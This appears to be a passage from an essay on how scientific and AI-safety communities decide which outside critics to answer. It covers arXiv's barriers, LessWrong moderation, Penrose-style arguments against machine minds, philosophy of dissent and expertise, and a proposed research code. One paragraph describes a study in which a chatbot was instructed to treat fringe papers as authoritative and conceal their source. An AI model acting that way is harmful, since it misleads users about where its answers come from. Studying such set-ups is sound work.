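1. Give the work to a different chatbot from a fresh account, without saying whose it is, and ask for a critical assessment. Decide beforehand how much weight its answer deserves.
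2. State a specific hypothesis that could turn out false, register what it predicts, then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the data and the chatbot's assessment, and politely ask for feedback.

The post adds that a chatbot's involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

The first step relies on a chatbot's judgment, which *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* had called unreliable two months earlier. Hiding the author's identity removes one reason for flattery, but it doesn't make the chatbot an expert. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected to the second step because plenty of good science involves no experiment, and some of it no hypothesis. Steiner preferred to ask whether authors know the state of the field and have done the work to make their idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people with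 a vague theory would seize on any exception. Steiner's question is fairer to someone with an unusual but sound idea, though people working alone would find eggsyntax's easier to answer honestly.

### How physicists do it

The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 as a free server that publishes papers before peer review, and most physics papers appear there first. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) describes how arXiv came to need barriers. In 1996 Ginsparg added a "general physics" section for papers by qualified people that were unwanted in the specialist sections. In 2004 arXiv began to require that established authors endorse newcomers, although newcomers with a university address could be admitted automatically. Ginsparg defined the community as people he and his colleagues respected, plus "the people they refer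 to us". Each month about 3,500 papers went into the specialist physics sections and about 30 into general physics.

*Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) reports that arXiv rejected just under 1 per cent of physics papers outright in the year to June 2015. Moderators had instructions to accept a paper if in doubt, and one recalled rejecting between three and five in ten years. The rejection rate understates the barrier, because it leaves out people who cannot find an endorser and so never submit a paper.

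Software does much of arXiv's screening. One program sorts papers into subjects by their technical vocabulary, and Ginsparg noticed that the papers it could not classify were often fringe ones. Another uses only the most common words in a language, and outsiders still stand out because they haven't learned to write like physicists. Neither program checks whether the argument is right. The moderators' decisions also help retrain the software, so it could reproduce their prejudices.

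ArXiv doesn't tell the public that physicists mostly ignore its general physics section. Reyes-Galindo describes a paper that moderators moved there even though its author worked at a well-regarded institution. A scientist who knew the paper's unusual techniques didn't think the author was a crank, but said its unexplained diagrams would make physicists suspicious.

In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy*, a later version of their paper, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2017) propose that officials identify fringe scientists by how they practise science instead of by whether they are rational. Mainstream physicists accept shared limits on which questions to ask and how to answer them, while fringe physicists leave far more to individual initiative. Bartlett interviewed 17 people active in fringe physics and attended three of their conferences. Many fringe physicists are well qualified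 and want to do physics better. Collins and colleagues call the area between the two groups "marshy ground". The foundations of quantum theory fell in this area for long periods, and journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. The subject later proved valuable for quantum computing and cryptography.

By this standard, AI risk researchers themselves had doubtful scientific standing, at best, in 2010. Their field still has few agreed methods, so screening out people who don't work the way insiders do is riskier there than in physics.

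Authors whom arXiv turns away can post their papers on viXra, an open server whose name is arXiv spelled backwards. Kelk and Devine (2012) compared papers from the two servers. On viXra, 90 per cent of the papers had a single author and 10 per cent had at least one citation, while on arXiv both figures were 35 per cent. The citation figures are weak evidence about quality, because physicists rarely read viXra and would miss a good paper there. But newcomers cannot easily judge quality from the papers themselves, since many look like ordinary physics. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes how specialists picked ten viXra papers in each of two areas of physics and loaded them into a customised chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to reveal where they came from. A newcomer who asked it a technical question would have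 no way of knowing that the answer was based on viXra papers.

### Higher barriers in 2026

Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, and a university email address is no longer enough. Jones (2026), in *arXiv cuts down on AI slop*, reports that the aim was to stop a rising number of fraudulent submissions. The rule also keeps out honest people who don't know anyone who could endorse them. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and that arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions".

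ArXiv has also introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-written material without checking it, as TNW reported. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* says that authors can appeal, and links the ban to a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted online. This rule is better than the one on endorsement, since anyone can check whether a reference exists, and unorthodox authors can avoid a ban by checking theirs. SocArXiv, a server for social science, had a much blunter rule. For about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026), it turned away papers on AI models and theories about the future of AI, which would have covered a good deal of AI risk research.

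Since 11 February, arXiv has required an English version of every paper, partly because translation software is free, according to Physics Today (2026). But *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* warns people who write in other languages against having a chatbot translate their posts, because readers will recognise its style and stop reading. It suggests that they post in broken English instead.

### What each mistake costs

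Gradowski, a philosopher of science, describes the dilemma as a paradox: scientists must protect established knowledge by discounting fringe theories, but must also value those theories because some lead to new discoveries. If LessWrong, for example, rejects three-quarters of 30 new users a day, it rejects about 8,000 a year. Spending an hour on each would take four people working full-time. If one submission in a thousand contained a valuable idea, they would find eight a year, spending 1,000 hours for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the idea, since one that prevented a catastrophe would justify far more time.

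Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is right. Moderators could estimate the rate by having someone else carefully reread a random sample of rejected posts, but a small sample would give only a rough estimate. If 400 reread posts contained nothing of value, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 130, or 60 good ideas a year.

Authors can contest a rejection by writing to the moderators, raising it in the monthly open discussion or publishing a post about the site's policy, though the moderators don't promise to change their minds. The rejected submissions are public, so outsiders can look for the moderators' mistakes. The mid-2025 log contains at least one possible mistake, a rejected comment from someone who said they had taught a course on AI safety at Princeton and offered to share the lecture slides. Physicists can still read papers that arXiv has moved to general physics,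 but arXiv publishes no such list of the papers it refuses.

Authors can make their work easier to evaluate by making specific claims. Titotal had no credentials in AI, but Lifland could check the criticism of *AI 2027* against a particular equation and line of code. By contrast, readers of a complete theory of mind have to accept a new vocabulary before they can check anything.

### The Discovery Institute on minds and machines

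The Discovery Institute, the main promoter of intelligent design, can publish its views without anyone's endorsement because it has its own press and news site. In 2018 it opened the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which argues that machines will never match human minds. The centre's director, Robert Marks, is an engineer at Baylor University who co-wrote a textbook on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He therefore criticises claims about AI as a specialist, though he works with an organisation that rejects mainstream biology.

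Marks sets out his case in *Non-Computable You* (2022). In outline, it runs:

1. A computer can only follow algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures.
2. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some well-defined problems have no algorithm. For instance, no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.
3. Human creativity, understanding and consciousness are not algorithmic either.
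4. So no computer will ever have them, however fast it becomes.

Turing's proof supports the second premise but not the third, because people also cannot solve the general problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. For more than 350 years, nobody knew whether Fermat's last theorem had a counterexample, and so whether a program searching for one would ever stop. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, which showed that the program would never stop, but their proof did not provide a method for deciding every other case.

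The physicist Roger Penrose tried to supply the missing step in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), developing an argument that the philosopher John Lucas had published in 1961. The argument uses a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, which applies to any fixed set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply, that covers basic arithmetic and that never contradicts itself. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. F cannot prove G, so G is true. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician's understanding must go beyond F. The same reasoning applies to any other such set of rules, so he concluded that no program can capture human mathematical understanding.

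The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, is that the mathematician knows only that *if* F never contradicts itself, then G is true. F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F never contradicts itself. If F described all of a person's mathematical reasoning, it would be enormously complicated, and the person might have no way to be sure it was free of contradictions. Penrose answered that mathematicians can trust their own considered methods. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the assumption that we can know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer.

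Penrose accepts evolution and later won a Nobel Prize in physics. The reply to his argument is just as strong or weak whoever uses the argument, and neither depends on the age of the earth. The institute has a motive for wanting the argument to succeed, since it has long campaigned against the view that matter is all there is, but readers can follow the logic for themselves.

Even if Marks were right, that would not show that AI is safe. The case for AI risk concerns what machines can do, and a machine could break into computers or design a weapon without being conscious or understanding anything in his sense. Marks seems to accept something like this, because he wrote another book urging the American military to keep developing lethal autonomous weapons.

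AI risk researchers do not seem to have published a detailed reply to the centre. The closest is Scott Aaronson's 2016 lecture replying to Penrose, which he gave before he worked on AI safety. He pointed out that a computer, like a mathematician, need not stick to one set of axioms or be infallible. This addresses the argument from Gödel's theorem but not Marks's separate claim that computers cannot be creative. Marks bases that claim on the "Lovelace test", which counts a program as creative only if its designers cannot explain how it produced its result. If an explanation has to trace the particular result step by step, today's AI models often pass, because their developers can seldom give one. If it is enough to say that the result followed from the program's training and code, no computer could ever pass, and Marks is assuming what he wants to prove.

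## Deciding which critics to answer

AI risk researchers do not seem to have answered Robert Marks in any detail, and LessWrong's moderators turn most newcomers away. Either choice may be reasonable, since nobody has time to answer everyone. But a field that ignores critics whenever it likes will keep its mistakes. Philosophers of science have tried to work out when researchers no longer have a duty to answer a critic.

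### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino starts with the scientific community, not the individual critic. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she argues that criticism improves what a community believes only under four conditions:

1. There are public venues where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. The community takes criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
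3. Members share some publicly known standards, so a critic can show that a claim fails on terms its defenders accept.
4. Members have equal intellectual authority, tempered by competence. Power and status don't settle arguments, though someone who knows more about a subject may deserve more weight on it.

AI risk researchers do fairly well on the first condition, and the correction of the *AI 2027* model after titotal's critique is a good example of the second. They do worst on the third. The concerned and sceptical forecasters who spent two months together in 2023 could not agree on which side had to prove its case, which a shared standard would have settled. LessWrong's moderators fell short on the fourth, and admitted enforcing their old rule on AI-written text much more consistently against newcomers than against established members.

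Critics also have to take criticism seriously. Ken Ham, who said that nobody could ever convince him the Bible was untrue, plainly doesn't. Most cases are harder to judge. George Combe, for example, surely believed he had answered Hamilton when he called phrenology an "estimative" science. In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), the philosopher Boaz Miller asks who should judge whether dissenters have ignored criticism, and when a community may stop engaging with them. Kirstin Borgerson had suggested a partial solution, separating the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge. If governments could act on a claim before scientists had settled it, companies would gain less by prolonging the argument. Miller replies that scientists still need to know when they may close a question.

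### When dissent does harm

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, ask when dissent holds knowledge back. They begin with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. The offer looks corrupt, but Biddle and Leuschner reject the two obvious explanations of what was wrong with it. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and people who want money or fame can still do good research. They propose instead that dissent from a claim harms knowledge if it meets all of these conditions:

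1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. The research avoids "producer risks" at the expense of "public risks". A producer risk is that an industry suffers because people believe a false claim of harm. A public risk is that the public suffers because people reject a true one.
4. The two risks fall largely on different people.

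Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, shows how these conditions combine. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harmful effects, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, although toxicologists had agreed to choose animals that do respond. Using these rats reduced the chance of wrongly finding the chemical harmful, which benefited manufacturers, but increased the chance of missing a real danger to the public.

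Biddle and Leuschner think such dissent slows science in two ways. Scientists waste time repeatedly answering the same objections, and some become afraid to study a subject or to state their conclusions firmly. An equally bad attack on Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative would have neither effect, because no powerful group stands to lose money if Einstein was right.

The conditions only partly fit AI. If AI could cause human extinction, wrongly rejecting that claim would be catastrophic, so the first condition holds. Marc Andreessen, who worries more about needless regulation than about a missed danger, seems to meet the third. But the field has few established standards for critics to break, and extinction would kill the owners of AI companies along with everyone else, so the risks don't fall neatly on different groups. AI risk researchers therefore cannot use this test to dismiss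 most people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. The risks are easier to separate for smaller harms, such as AI agents breaking into other people's computers.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone should use it. They point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or say childhood vaccines are unsafe go against drug companies' interests, so the third and fourth conditions miss two of the most harmful cases. Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they never claimed to cover every case. The objection to the second condition is more serious. Opponents often disagree about whether somebody has broken a rule, because one group sees a signal where the other sees noise.

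Biddle and Leuschner's main example supports this. They present McIntyre and McKitrick's attack on the hockey stick as harmful dissent because, they say, the two discarded a real pattern as noise. They also write that the National Research Council's committee "vindicated" Mann's team, but they don't mention that the committee found Mann's method biased and advised against using it. Anyone who had applied their test in 2005 would have had a principled reason to ignore a correct criticism. De Melo-Martín and Intemann had reason to fear this kind of mistake when they called targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous" in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014).

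Miller tries to fix the test. In his version, dissent is inappropriate if it came from a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying, if accepting it would spread the risks of error unfairly, or if its standards of evidence make an unwelcome result almost impossible. As an example of the third condition, he describes a company researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybirds. Nearly all of them died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

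Fairness is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about the risks. Those who denied that HIV causes AIDS blamed the illness on the drugs given to patients, so each side thought the other was endangering them. Miller sides with whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That works for AIDS but not for extinction from AI, where people disagree about which view that is. His rule about evidence is more useful here because anyone can apply it by reading how a study was set up. It also applies to AI risk researchers. If they take a model's bad behaviour as evidence of danger, and its good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding something, no test could count in the model's favour.

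*On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that dissent does harm only when research is skewed and there is an effective way of spreading it to the public, while hidden agendas and severe consequences just make harmful dissent easier. This helps in choosing whom to answer, since it is much easier to see how far an argument has spread than why its author made it.

### Signs of expertise

A person who cannot follow the research needs some other way to choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five signs: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials and ratings from other experts, interests, and track record. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* presents much the same list as questions for policy makers to use when they cannot judge the claims themselves and must decide whom to believe.

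Someone who can't follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a reasonable though inconclusive sign of greater knowledge. A quick, smooth delivery is a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce it without knowing more. In the dispute over *AI 2027*, readers could see, without reading the code, that its authors had conceded a bug.

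Credentials help less with AI risk than with medicine. They show that established authorities consider a person competent in a field's methods and basic facts, but no such authority exists for forecasts about superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and LeCun disagrees with the other two about the risk of extinction from AI. Their credentials show that all three understand neural networks. That is a good reason to hear them out, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

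Ten experts who agree are no better evidence than one if nine of them simply trust the tenth. Goldman shows that agreement can be worthless as evidence even when people don't always copy. Suppose a colleague repeats a leader's opinion 80 per cent of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong. The colleague's agreement is then no evidence that the leader is right. If the colleague would agree 80 per cent of the time when the leader is right but only 40 per cent when the leader is wrong, the agreement doubles the odds that the leader is right. Goldman adds that people in the same field often share an influence even if they never copy each other. Many AI risk researchers have read *Superintelligence*, for instance. When two groups are close in size, the smaller one can provide better evidence if its members are more reliable and more independent.

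As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a stake, and a listener has nothing else to go on, it makes sense to trust the other, but in AI both usually have a stake. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, such as exaggerating findings to attract funding, because a listener who asks a second expert from the same field will hear the same exaggeration. AI risk researchers are open to this suspicion because they depend on a few large funders, so criticism from people with other sources of income is especially valuable to them.

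Goldman thinks track record may be the best sign of expertise. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly makes such predictions correctly must know something about the subject. Many predictions about AI can be checked within a year or two.

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had expected the progress that leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Many people had accused Todd's March 2025 article on AI timelines of repeating company hype, but its figures for the end of 2026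 also turned out to be too cautious.

A different choice of forecasts gives nearly the opposite impression. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By mid-August it had settled five and marked four of them as missed, including Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold, and the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd asked how far off people were and in which direction, which is fairer to someone who was nearly right. But 18 months of rapid progress will also make anyone who always predicts rapid progress look more accurate.

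Todd's results are a reason to give less weight to critics who say that AI is improving slowly, and to trust company leaders on the speed of progress more than their financial interests would suggest. The results provide little evidence about whether fast-improving AI would kill everyone. Nobody can build a track record on that question, because extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

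### A worked example

Researchers also have to decide what to read, long before they decide whom to believe. The numbers in this example are imaginary.

Suppose a research group receives 200 criticisms a year, ten of which are both new and correct. People with relevant credentials send 45 of the 200, including five of the correct ones. Reading a criticism takes an hour, and replying takes ten. After reading, the group recognises eight in ten of the correct criticisms and wrongly thinks that one in ten of the others deserves an answer. It loses 100 hours building on a mistake for each correct criticism it misses, but it misses none if it answers everyone.

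| Policy | Hours reading | Hours replying | Hours lost to missed criticisms | Total | Total with harm from publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Read only authors with credentials | 45 | 80 | 600 | 725 | 805 |
| Read everything, answer what looks right | 200 | 270 | 200 | 670 | 1,050 |
| Answer everyone | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,200 | 6,000 |

Leaving aside any harm from publicity, reading everything and screening by argument is the best policy by a small margin. Reading the 155 authors without credentials and answering some of them takes 345 hours, and it catches four correct criticisms that would have wasted 400 hours if missed. Screening by author is better if each missed criticism wastes less than about 86 hours. If only one in a thousand of these authors had a good point, as may be true of LessWrong's queue, reading them all would be worthwhile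 only if a missed criticism wasted about 2,500 hours or more. Some missed criticisms would do far more harm than that, for example if a company released a dangerous model because of a flaw in a safety test.

The group can do better by asking each critic for a short statement of the exact claim and where the mistake is. If it can judge these statements just as well in 15 minutes each, the total is 520 hours for reading everything and about 691 for screening by author.

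The last column supposes that every public reply to a mistaken critic does 20 hours' worth of harm by bringing the bad argument new listeners. Reading everything now does worse than reading nothing, because it leads to 19 such replies. Screening by author leads to only four, and would be better than reading everything even if each reply did only four hours' worth of harm. But only publishing the reply causes this harm. The group will often discover that a critic is wrong while working on the answer, and it can then send the answer privately. If it always does so, the harm disappears and reading everything is best again.

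The case for replying is also stronger when a mistaken critic already has a large audience. A reply then brings the critic few new listeners, and Schmid and Betsch's experiments suggest that the existing listeners would find the critic more persuasive if no one replied.

### Choosing a response

Ignoring a critic is reasonable when few people have heard them and their argument is too vague to check or already has an answer. Biddle and Leuschner accept that scientists may sometimes ignore baseless political objections, but think scientists must respond once powerful think tanks, major newspapers and politicians are spreading them. When a researcher doesn't reply, though, nobody else can tell whether they considered the argument or never read it. LessWrong partly avoids this problem by publishing rejected posts, usually with a reason for the rejection.

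Some objections come up every week, such as the claim that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. A prewritten answer saves time, and Swoboda and colleagues' numbered versions of common arguments could serve as a first draft. But whoever writes the answer chooses which version of the objection to address, so a critic with a better version may get a link to a reply that misses the point. Prewritten answers about AI also go out of date quickly, so readers need a way to report outdated ones.

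A specific new claim deserves a direct written exchange, whoever makes it. Through such exchanges, titotal got a model corrected and Scott Aaronson got Steven Pinker to explain what he meant by "incoherent". But researchers have limited time for correspondence, and they will be tempted to answer Pinker, who brings readers, before a stranger with a better argument. They could reduce this bias by choosing at random among the criticisms that pass a first reading.

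Joint work takes much longer and makes sense mainly with specialist critics who would accept some of the same evidence. It can show where the two sides disagree even when it doesn't bring them closer, as happened in 2023. But the critics who agree to take part are likely to be the more reasonable ones, so the results may not represent the rest. A joint statement can also make readers think the two sides have settled more than they have.

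When a court, regulator or legislature is about to decide something, the critic's argument may become policy whether or not scientists answer it. Testifying is worthwhile if the decision-makers have to explain their decision, as the judge at Dover did. If they have already made up their minds, as in Kansas, a witness mostly helps them look fair. Written evidence is safer because a later judge can still use it, although 450 pages of it did not stop the Environmental Protection Agency from repealing its endangerment finding.

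A stage debate can reach people who would never read a long exchange, and Kenneth Miller's in Tampa seems to have done some good. But stage debates reward the polish that Goldman warns about. AI risk researchers should usually offer critics a narrow question and a written exchange, as Eugenie Scott did with creationists. If they do debate on stage, they can publish answers afterwards to any points they didn't have time to address.

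### A code for AI safety research

All these responses work better if critics can see the evidence. In July 2026 Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of research conduct in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Its eight principles require researchers, among other things, to publish code and data, report failures as well as successes, get an outside team to attack their main safety claims, and keep a list of what they don't know.

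Navaie checked ten papers from the field as a pilot. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central result. Authors readily say that they might be wrong, but hardly anyone seems to check. The sample is so small that the true share of papers with outside checks could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie judged all ten alone, but the contrast is still striking.

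The code sets stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. A speculative paper only has to label its guesses, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method makes AI safer needs an outside check, and a claim used to justify a model release or a government decision must meet all eight principles. Researchers may withhold material that could help someone do harm, but a committee with at least one independent member has to approve this and sign a public log. Anyone who thinks the restriction is unjustified can appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members must be new.

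Outsiders could check much more under these rules than they can now. Any researcher could report an error on a public page, where the authors' response would stay on record. A lottery would pick some important claims for independent testing, so a company could not choose which of its results were tested. But sensitive material would go only to "vetted third parties", and the code doesn't specify who would vet them, so an unaffiliated critic might never get access to it.

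The code is also stricter about claims of safety than claims of danger. A paper reporting that a model schemes against its users would need a preregistered plan and shared materials, but it would need outside replication only if someone used it to justify a decision. Summerfield and colleagues complain that a small circle of believers wrote most of those papers, which suggests that the code should require replication in every case. And if campaigners used the extinction argument to call for a ban, the code would require independent verification of a forecast that no outside team could replicate.

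Navaie also describes the eighth principle first as a duty to keep speculation apart from fact and later as a duty to explain how a result should guide decisions. This inconsistency needs fixing before anyone uses the principle to score papers. A greater obstacle is that a company that adopts the code alone will bear costs its competitors avoid. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require the code, and funders to spend 5 to 10 per cent of their AI safety budgets on people who propose credible ways to refute prominent claims. That money could pay for work like titotal's.
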